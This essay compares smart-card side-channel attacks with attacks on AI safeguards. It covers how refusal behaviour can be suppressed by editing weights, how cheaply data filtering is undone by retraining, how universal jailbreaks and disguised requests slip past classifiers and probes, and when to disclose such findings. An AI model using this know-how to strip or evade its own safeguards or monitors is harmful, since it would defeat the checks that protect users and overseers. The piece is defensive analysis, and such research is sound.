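The weights contain some redundancy that nobody designed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensated for the removal of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. This compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

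Some of this compensation comes from later perceptron layers that normally cancel part of what earlier components contribute. If a head adds 10 points to the score of the correct next word and a later layer subtracts 4, removing the head lowers the score by only 6, because the later layer no longer has anything to cancel. A researcher who measured the head's contribution by removing it would therefore underestimate it by 4 points.

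Neither paper is about refusal. If refusal behaves similarly, self-repair makes it harder to study, because removing an important component can have little visible effect. There is little sign that self-repair makes refusal much sturdier. Suppressing the single direction found in 2024 made models far less likely to refuse, so any compensation was too weak to matter much to an attacker.

A network also has no equivalent of the chip's comparison step, which stops the chip when its two results disagree. A model with a missing part still produces an answer. Retraining changes what the parts do without removing any of them, so self-repair may have nothing to compensate for.

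### Leaving the secret out

An attacker can't extract a key from a chip that doesn't hold it. For example, a door reader that only checks signatures needs just the public key, so someone who takes it apart learns nothing secret. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that remain once a model's weights are released.

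In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, scoring no better than chance on one of the two tests.

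O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but steps on a model of this size are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. One run would cost about $50, or half a cent per step. (The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which may be the harder part.)

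In one experiment, researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80, or roughly 0.4% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. Both the loss from filtering and the cost of undoing it grew with model size, so the cost for a frontier model could be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

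Filtering individual tokens out of training data removes more knowledge than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe how much the models failed to learn in their original training. An attacker who starts from the finished model doesn't need 7,000 times as much computing to restore the knowledge.

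In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained the model against medical text at regular intervals while it was learning everything else. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in this one. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels.

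Researchers also dispute why filtered models resist retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that the absence of information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Similarly, if two people know no Portuguese, the one who speaks Spanish will learn it faster. When Rosati and colleagues tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, and they suspect that filtering contributed little or nothing to the original result. However, their tests ran for about 300 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, so they show that the advantage is fragile early in retraining but not that it never existed.

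Filtering is even harder when useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking and defending against hackers. They also point out that models can sometimes infer facts that don't appear explicitly in their training data. A random key has neither problem, because it has no other use and nobody can deduce it from other documents.

Filtering training data also does not affect information supplied with the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the summary containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented the models from using the summaries in this way. But none of the defences they tested held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

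O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a small model answering factual questions, but less so for one that can explain a paper and help apply it. The owner of a closed model could also benefit from this limitation by keeping sensitive material in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users.

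### New keys, new filters and closed accounts

If a chip has to hold a secret, its designer can limit how long the secret stays useful. Kocher and colleagues consider this the easiest and most effective defence against side channels. If a card uses one 256-bit key for 65,536 operations and must keep 192 bits of it unknown, each operation can leak only about a thousandth of a bit, and no designer can confirm that a leak is that small.

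If the card instead replaces its key with a scrambled version after every operation, each key can leak only when the card derives it, uses it, or derives the next one. As long as these three leaks total less than 64 bits, or about 21 bits each, the attacker never learns enough to find the key. The bank's computer must be able to find the current key without repeating every step since the card was new, which it can do if the keys form a tree. Each step from the root key applies one of two scrambling functions, so the computer can reach any of more than four billion keys in 32 steps.

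The owner of a closed model can do something similar by updating its filters. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the controls took effect. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic adds that the technique exposed nothing unique to Fable, because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

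A new filter blocks one technique but leaves intact whatever else attackers have learned about the model, whereas a new key makes everything they knew about the old key worthless. Developers therefore try to find the next technique before attackers do. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. It tested that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

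Anthropic also leaves a margin for error by having its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, for which it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Limiting queries and closing accounts is similar to limiting the use of a key, but weaker. If an attack takes 1,000 attempts and the owner closes an account after 50 blocked requests, the attacker needs 20 accounts. Each account reaches the same model, so what the attacker learned from earlier accounts still applies. How much these limits slow an attack depends mainly on how hard it is to open another account. An owner can also be stricter with users it already suspects. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially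 high-risk.

All of this depends on the owner running the model, so none of it protects an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

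## Where does the comparison with cryptographic chips fail?

Replacing a card's key can restore its security after an attack, but a model has no key to replace. This is the most obvious difference between a chip and a model, but others may matter more to an attacker.

### No key and no brute-force cost

A full search for a 128-bit AES key takes up to 2^128 attempts, which gives cryptographers a fixed point for measuring losses. Power analysis reduced the search to 4,096 guesses, or 2^12, so it removed

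128 − 12 = 116

bits of security. (Nobody has proved that AES has no faster mathematical attack, so 128 is strictly a ceiling.)

Counting in bits also works for an unfinished attack. When a laboratory has measured only part of a key, ENISA requires it to consider how an attacker would get the rest, for instance by exhaustive search. At a billion keys a second, an attacker who knows 90 of the 128 bits can find the other 38 in less than five minutes, while one who knows only 48 would need up to 38 million years to find the other 80. Neither can read the message until the whole key is right, because decrypting AES with a nearly correct key produces gibberish.

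A safeguard has no equivalent list of keys. Counting wordings of a harmful request instead would give a score that depends on which wordings are included, and there is no agreed list. If one wording in 1,000 gets past a filter, a person who picks wordings at random needs about 1,000 attempts, which is roughly 10 bits. Adding a million clumsy wordings that the filter easily catches would raise the score without improving the filter.

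Safeguards can also fail partially. The altered copy of GLM-5.3 still refused some clearly harmful requests, and the ruined version of Qwen3-8B complied with almost anything but retained much less knowledge. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests would fall short of the 75% threshold that FAR.AI's testers chose, but it would still satisfy most people who want one answer.

Money is a reasonable substitute for bits as a measure of security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists prices from $58 to an estimated $14,000 or more, a ratio of at least 240, or about 8 bits. These prices are useful to someone choosing between models, but they reflect the methods the testers tried, whereas 2^128 is the number of tries that guarantees a successful attack.

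The nearest equivalent to brute force may be getting the same help elsewhere, from another model, a textbook or an expert. No sensible attacker would spend more money or time defeating a safeguard than that would take, so it sets an upper limit. But the limit falls whenever somebody releases a more capable open-weight model. Researchers can still compare the dollars or hours an attack takes with and without inside knowledge, but they have no fixed scale for the result.

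### A boundary learned from examples

AES has an exact specification, and every correct program produces the same output from the same message and key. When a smart card leaks its key, engineers can therefore say that the cipher is sound and the card is at fault. Refusal training has no such specification. Developers train the model on examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, and it learns a boundary between them. The model still refuses some harmless requests and answers some harmful ones.

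By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, whereas nobody has broken the full AES cipher from outside. This suggests that many safeguards are more like Crypto-1, the weak cipher in MIFARE Classic chips, than like AES, so an attacker may need no inside knowledge to defeat them.

However, the comparison requires only that inside knowledge makes an attack cheaper, not that the safeguard is sound. The inexact boundary limits the saving, because if the cheapest attack from outside costs *B*, inside knowledge can't save more than *B*. For AES, *B* is so large that any practical attack through a side channel saves nearly all of it. For Grok 4.5, *B* was at most $58, so no discovery about its internals could have saved an attacker more than that on finding such a jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5, the limit is unknown but probably above $14,000.

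Inside knowledge can save an attacker at most the time an attack would take without it, so the maximum saving rises as safeguards improve. When the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold, this maximum rose by the same factor. The comparison with chips is therefore weakest for badly defended models, and should become more apt as developers block the easy attacks that don't require inside knowledge.

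### Seeing everything and changing it

A chip attacker gets noisy, partial measurements, while a person who runs an open-weight model can read every activation exactly. This is one reason the conditions that masking requires do not hold for these models. Only white-box cryptography gives an attacker comparable access, and its defences also have a poor record.

The two attackers also have different goals. An attacker who uses power analysis on a card wants to extract a secret key and usually needs the card to keep working as designed. Power analysis has no counterpart to tampering with a model, where the attacker's goal is an altered model that behaves differently.

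Fault attacks are a closer comparison. An attacker who disturbs a chip so that it skips a security check disables the check without learning any secret, much as someone can suppress a model's refusals. But the fault lasts only an instant and the attacker has to produce it again on the next chip, whereas a change to a model's weights persists and anyone can copy the modified file.

Perfect access doesn't make the problem easy, though. In power analysis, the attacker knows the formula for the value they are looking for but has trouble measuring it. An attacker with open weights can easily get exact measurements but has no such formula, so they still have to work out which of the billions of numbers matter for refusal and how those numbers work together.

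The comparison with chips fits users of a closed model better. They see only the model's replies, which vary between attempts, so much of the statistics of noisy measurement still applies.

### When is an explanation good enough?

An attacker who has recovered a key can check it by encrypting one known message. A wrong 128-bit key has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing the right 16 bytes of output, so a match confirms the key. It also shows that the attacker's assumption about the leak was accurate enough to recover the key, even if it was that power use depends only on the number of 1s in a byte, which is rarely exactly true.

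Explanations of neural networks have no test this decisive. The clearest example comes from networks far smaller than any chatbot, with about a hundred units in their main layer, which learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging things, such as five people in five chairs. There are 120 of them, and doing one after another always gives a third. The order matters. If people sit in the order ABCDE, swapping chairs 1 and 2 and then chairs 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The network receives two permutations and has to name the combined one, so it has only

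120 × 120 = 14,400

possible inputs, and researchers can check them all.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed the first detailed explanation. Mathematicians can write each permutation as a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and picks the permutation that best fits the product.

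The evidence looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Removing the part of the calculation that corresponded to the main product matrix made the network do worse than random guessing. Replacing the activity of the relevant units with the exact matrix entries reduced the network's error by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same kind on the same task but reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. In their account, the units sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the person in chair 5 to chair 1.

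Their example of a unit shows how this could work. The first permutation moves the person in chair 5 to some chair *x*. The second brings somebody to chair 1 from some chair *y*. The person from chair 5 ends up in chair 1 only if *x* and *y* are the same. The unit adds one score for *x* and another for *y*:

| Chair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if this is *x* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
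| Score if this is *y* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both are chair 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 4, it is −2 − 2 = −4. The total is zero exactly when the chairs match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final chairs, and the answers together identify the combined permutation.

A unit in these networks passes on only positive totals, so totals of −4 and 0 have the same effect on the next layer, and other units have to supply the missing information. Stander and colleagues therefore had every unit pass on the absolute value of its total. The networks' error fell further, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well.

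Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, that both explanations were incomplete. Each had correctly described individual units but not how the units combine. The missing structure was a small set of arrows that the matrices rearrange among themselves, with at least one unit for each pair of arrows. This also explained why networks in the first paper learned one representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs 5 arrows and so 5 × 5 = 25 units, while the rarer one needs 10 arrows and 100 units.

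Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that builds an idealised network, calculates how far the real network could depart from it, and guarantees a minimum accuracy for the real one. If the explanation captures the important structure, the program should guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to check every input. They ran the test on 100 trained networks. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which departed from the explanation.

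The coset explanation yielded no guarantee for any network. This doesn't prove it wrong, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program and may do so too cautiously. More worryingly, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that had supported the explanation, this time on a network for which it could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Experiments that intervene in a network can therefore seem to confirm a wrong explanation of how it works.

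More recent work has proved parts of this for simplified cases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each unit towards a single representation, as the first paper had observed. The proof covers only a simplified network whose units square their totals, and an idealised form of training on every possible input. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple networks learn the representations one at a time when they combine longer sequences. For deeper networks, it shows that efficient solutions exist but not that training finds them.

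Barez and colleagues use the first three papers to argue that even rigorous explanations are only the best that current evidence supports. The task in those papers had a complete list of inputs and well-understood mathematics, yet researchers needed three attempts to explain about half of the networks. Refusal in language models has neither advantage, so accounts of it will probably have to be revised again.

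An attacker doesn't need a complete explanation of how refusal works. If an altered model answers harmful requests and is otherwise as capable as before, the attacker's understanding was good enough. This test is less conclusive than checking a recovered key, since it covers only the requests somebody tried, but it is quick and inexpensive to repeat. Showing that no other weakness exists is much harder, and this is also true of chips. The flaw that Roche found had gone undetected through about 80 evaluations. Incomplete explanations therefore do little to weaken the comparison as far as attacks are concerned.

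### From one model to another

Chips of the same type share a circuit and a program, which is why Roche could attack a YubiKey fifteen days after succeeding with a similar card. Copies of an open-weight model have even more in common, because their weights are identical. But two models trained separately can differ internally even when their developers used the same method and data.

Chughtai et al. trained 50 networks on the five-chair task, changing only the random numbers used to start and run the training. The networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in each. A proof by He et al. may explain the differences, though it covers a simpler class of tasks, in which the order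 of the inputs doesn't matter. It shows that a unit almost always ends up with whichever representation happened to be strongest in it at the start.

Barez and colleagues see something similar in larger models. Some computational patterns recur across models and tasks, but the evidence that models converge on the same internal representations is weaker, and recent studies have found that evidence fragile.

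Even within one model, a finding about refusal in one language may not hold in others. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) discusses earlier work in which a refusal direction found with English requests also worked in 14 languages. The paper confirms that refusal is shared across languages in some architectures, but not in those where the representation of harmless requests depends more on the language. In those architectures, editing the weights involved in safety also interferes with the model's handling of language.

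This difference is smaller than it looks, because cards of the same type normally have different keys. Power analysis gives an attacker a method that they must apply separately to each new key. Similarly, a method for finding where a model represents refusal can work on many models, but the attacker has to find the location again in each one. However, a location found in an open-weight model is right for every copy of that model, while a key usually opens only one card. The closest parallel is a master key shared by all the cards in a system.

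### Repair

ENISA says that a card generation normally lasts about three to five years and that system-wide keys may change on a similar timescale. An attack that takes a year may therefore be worthwhile if the card contains a key that the whole system uses, but an attack that takes a week is useless if the card has its own key and the bank blocks the card within days of a reported loss.

The owner of a closed model can act much faster than a bank that issues cards. Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 took less than three weeks and reached every user at once, while replacing a generation of cards takes at least 50 times as long. Banks can partly make up for this delay by blocking suspicious payments on their own computers, much as the owner of a closed model can add a filter without retraining the model.

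Nobody can do either for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Its developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants harmful help will keep the old file.

Cards expire, and a bank can refuse to accept an old one, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it without permission. An open-weight model from 2025 can still do everything it could do when it was released. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to use it when much better models are available, but each of those has the same problem.

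| Idea from chip security | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an attack takes less effort than devising it | Fully | People can share instructions, programs and altered models |
| A rough account of the inside can be enough for an attack | Fully | The attacker needs a result, not a complete explanation |
| Inside knowledge makes an attack cheaper | Partly | It can't save more than the cheapest attack from outside costs |
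| What works on one product works on similar ones | Partly | Methods often transfer, but exact locations hold only for copies of the same model |
| A fault can switch off a check | Partly | Tampering does the same to refusals, but the change is permanent and easy to copy |
| Owners can limit the damage after an attack | Partly | Owners of closed models can do so quickly, but nobody can correct downloaded weights |
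| Noise makes the attacker collect more measurements | Partly | It can slow users of a closed model, but anyone with the weights reads exact values |
| Lost security can be counted in bits | Not at all | A safeguard has no key and no agreed brute-force cost |
| The design is sound and only the device leaks | Not at all | A learned boundary makes mistakes even when nothing leaks |

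## Who gains more from published findings, attackers or defenders?

Researchers who work out how a model refuses harmful requests have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Paul Kocher and his colleagues at Cryptography Research faced the same choice in the late 1990s, when they had an attack that worked on every smart card they tried.

### How power analysis became public

Cryptography Research spent about a year and a half working with card vendors before it announced the attacks, according to its *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks*. Kit Rodgers, who ran the company's licensing, gives more detail in SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005). Kocher's team first showed the attack to Visa, the electronic-cash scheme Mondex and other card issuers, who brought their chip and card suppliers to see it. Under non-disclosure agreements,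 the team showed the suppliers how to mask secrets and reduce leaks, and told them it would ask for licence fees once it had patents.

The Australian Financial Review broke the story on 6 June 1998, and a few days later Kocher and colleagues announced the attacks on a public mailing list. They believed that no smart card on the market was immune. The public learned more about the attack than about the defence, because the announcement explained the attack on DES step by step but only outlined the countermeasures, and it mentioned pending patents.

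The card industry replied that the attack worked only in laboratories and that nobody had broken a card in actual use. Metzger (1998), in *Kocher's power monitoring attack in NY Times*, mocked the executives who told the newspaper that they already knew about the problem and that it wasn't serious. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) warned in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that defending against the attack was hard and that a good theory of defences was some way off.

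That theory began to appear about a year later. In August 1999, Kocher and colleagues presented their full paper and Chari's group presented its proof about masking at the same cryptography conference. Goubin and Patarin, who published their version that year, worked for a card maker and may have heard about the attack early. In 2011, Kocher and colleagues wrote that they had been surprised by how quickly other researchers took up the subject.

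A private warning made sense because so few companies had to act. In 2005, six manufacturers made about 96% of the chips for smart cards. But eighteen months was too short to replace the cards themselves. If a card generation lasts three to five years, as ENISA estimates, most cards in use would still have been vulnerable even if a protected chip had gone on sale on the first day. Seven years after the announcement, Kocher reported in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* (2005) that most products his company tested for resistance to power analysis still failed. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any thefts, because nobody knows how soon criminals would have used an earlier announcement.

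Protection against power analysis spread over the following decade, and Cryptography Research profited from it. The company announced its patents in April 2004 and a licensing programme that November. Rodgers claimed that by then virtually every new chip card used the patented countermeasures. Infineon (2008) announced that it had bought a licence. Rambus, a chip-technology company, later agreed to buy Cryptography Research for $342.5 million (Mann, 2011, *Rambus acquires Cryptography Research*). Rambus went on to count over five billion licensed products a year and noted that many leading security standards required protection against power analysis. These requirements gave manufacturers a reason to pay for protection that cardholders couldn't see.

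The patents also gave Cryptography Research a commercial reason to keep its countermeasures private at first and to publicise the threat later. Most interpretability researchers have no fix to sell, but those who work for AI companies may have other commercial reasons to publish or withhold their findings.

### What probes have added

The clearest benefit defenders have gained from looking inside models is a way to screen requests with less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's current filters, which use a probe as the first stage, with three designs that have no probe. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail that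 an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

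The last design needs about an eighth as much computing as the one above it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. In a month of traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger filter.

It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to break. At the vulnerability rate of the design in the third row, testers would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none by chance almost half the time. Even at the rate in the first row, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also involved different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed over time. Outside the paid programme, experts found universal jailbreaks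 for the third design, using considerable effort and automated tools.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that probes add something new. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and the small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Their scores also agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that a second safeguard helps most when it works differently from the first. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the recorded attacks, but the attackers hadn't designed them to defeat it.

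Google's researchers had more mixed results with requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. The next table gives error rates from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, on the same task.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
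| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attack requests in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed requests in known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed requests disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The paper describes it in one place as better than the language models, but Flash has a slightly lower overall error in the main results (2.04% compared with 2.64%), so "about as good" would be fairer. A combination that uses Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain did slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

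These error rates explain why companies use probes as a first screen. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack (an invented figure). In a million short requests, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag some 7,000 harmless requests. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many customers, but having a slower model check them takes far less computation than having it check all million.

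Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini. According to the paper, the probes don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A miss rate of 42.5% on disguised requests supports this.

Two competing companies could learn from each other's work on probes because both published their methods, and neither had to reveal the numbers inside its own probe. The Google team tested a probe design that Cunningham and others had published in 2025, found that it raised too many false alarms on very long inputs, and developed alternatives. An older type of probe missed 88% of the attacks in such inputs, compared with 3% for the one the team chose.

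Building a probe doesn't require much understanding of the model, however. Developers train it on labelled examples to recognize activations that tend to accompany harmful requests. Template attacks on chips work in much the same way. The defender's advantage here comes mostly from access to the weights, which attackers on a closed model lack.

### Testing with the design in hand

Defenders can also use inside knowledge to test a system before releasing it. In his 2005 paper, Kocher compared laboratories that test chips without design information to laboratories that have full documentation. Testing without design information is cheap and catches badly protected products, but a countermeasure can pass and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Kocher also noticed that some vendors chose weaker laboratories because those laboratories charged less and passed more products.

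With full documentation, testers can measure what the chip leaks with its randomized countermeasures switched off, then switch them back on to see how much they help. For the strongest assurance, the designer has to make a claim that others can check, such as Kocher's example of a device that keeps 90 bits of security as long as each transaction leaks no more than 5 bits. Roche's discovery showed that even full access doesn't guarantee security.

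AI developers can do the first part of this. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, which was like testing a chip with its countermeasures off. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers also test their safeguards against attackers who know everything about them. But no developer can yet make a claim about refusal training as precise as Kocher's figure of 5 bits.

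Interpretability has added less to these tests than its supporters hoped. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for examining a model's internals gave automated auditors no clear advantage over auditors that only prompted the model. They also warn about false confidence, since an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one in the other 70%. They want researchers to report how much of a model they examined.

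### Who can act on a finding?

Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". A person who knows which features a monitor watches may be able to avoid triggering them, and a method for correcting a model's false beliefs can also insert new ones. They advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, withhold some of them, and work with developers on fixes first. But they oppose restricting the field, because openness lets other people check results and find failures that might otherwise go unnoticed.

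The owner of a closed model gains more from published findings than an attacker does. The owner has the weights and can use a finding directly, while an attacker has to hope that something learned from another model carries over. The owner can also add a filter within weeks. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues described the weaknesses of the earlier filters in the same paper that introduced the replacements.

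The advice to work with developers is much less useful once people have downloaded a model, because the developer can't repair their copies. Attackers and defenders then have the same weights and can read the same paper, but attackers can use the finding against those copies, while the developer can use it only in its next model.

*Science of Safe AI*, by Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), reports on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. They likewise write that understanding which internal circuits produce harmful behaviour could help an attacker target a model more precisely but may also enable defences. They don't estimate which effect is larger. They also doubt that many findings are ready for either use, since some studies cover only toy examples and results may not carry over to other models or tasks.

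An earlier debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, was mainly about the danger of speeding up AI development rather than helping attackers. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* asked whether understanding networks would help companies build more capable ones faster than it helped anyone make them safe. A comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* traces the discussion to H3, a new network design that some safety researchers feared had grown out of interpretability work, though the commenter thought H3 alone shouldn't change many minds.

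The original post recommended sharing work that could greatly increase capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. The researchers it quoted disagreed about how much secrecy was sensible:

- Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings internally, kept them from the outside world and promised not to use them to make AI more capable.
- Neel Nanda, who later worked on the Gemini probes, wanted a large field that included academics. He thought that choosing good research questions mattered more than publication rules, and that beginners worried too much.
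- Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

Soares's proposal could work for a weakness in a closed model if the community included the model's owner. For an open-weight model, the community would have to keep the weakness secret even though anyone can download and study the model. A refusal mechanism in a public model is probably easier to rediscover than NXP's secret cipher, which outsiders had to work out from chips and radio messages. Casper's suggestion avoids that problem but also gives up defensive uses, such as probes that take little compute, which would not exist without research on reading activations.

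### Withholding, delaying and publishing

The value of a delay depends on how long a repair takes. Suppose a researcher tells the developer about a weakness today and publishes it after a delay *D*. The developer needs a time *F* to fix it everywhere, and an attacker working alone would discover it after a time *T*. Attackers can then use the weakness for a period of

max(0, *F* − min(*D*, *T*))

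Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks, so delaying publication by a month would have left attackers no time to exploit the weakness unless one of them had found it first. If a generation of smart cards lasts three to five years, Cryptography Research's eighteen-month delay would leave attackers one and a half to three and a half years. Developers can't repair weights that people have already downloaded, so a delay only postpones the first attack.

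A delay can still be useful because people eventually replace models. If people want to use a particular open-weight model for two years, a delay of eighteen months from its release leaves attackers six months. But the same finding may work on the model's successor, and the delay helps there only if the developer uses the time to build in a more durable defence. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood the full range of tampering.

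Telling a developer about a finding is much more useful before an open-weight release than after it, because the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, postpone the release or keep the model closed.

| Option | Closed model | Open-weight model before release | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full at once | Attackers may have an advantage until the owner adds a fix | The developer can still change the model or hold it back | Attackers can use the finding immediately |
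| Tell the developer, publish later | The owner can usually fix the problem first | The developer has more time to decide | Attacks start later, but existing copies stay vulnerable |
| Publish the finding, withhold instructions | Attackers have to work out the details while the owner repairs the model | Attackers have no weights to practise on yet | Each attacker has to work out the details until somebody shares them |

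Smart-card certifiers score the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. When instructions are withheld, an attacker has to work out the attack, which takes more effort than repeating it. This holds only until somebody shares a program or an altered model, which took just days for GLM-5.3.

Researchers who withhold details also make their results harder to check. Later researchers could correct the first explanations of the permutation networks because the earlier teams had published their methods. A developer who relies on an unpublished account of how models refuse requests may build a safeguard on a mistake that outsiders would have caught.

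The harm from publication also depends on what attackers could already do. They could already remove safeguards from open-weight models by retraining them, so keeping the 2024 refusal finding secret would have protected those models only to the extent that the finding made attacks cheaper or easier. A finding that gave attackers a cheap way to defeat the safeguards of a well-defended closed model could do far more damage on the day of publication. A short delay also works best in that case, because the owner can repair the model before anyone else reads about the weakness.
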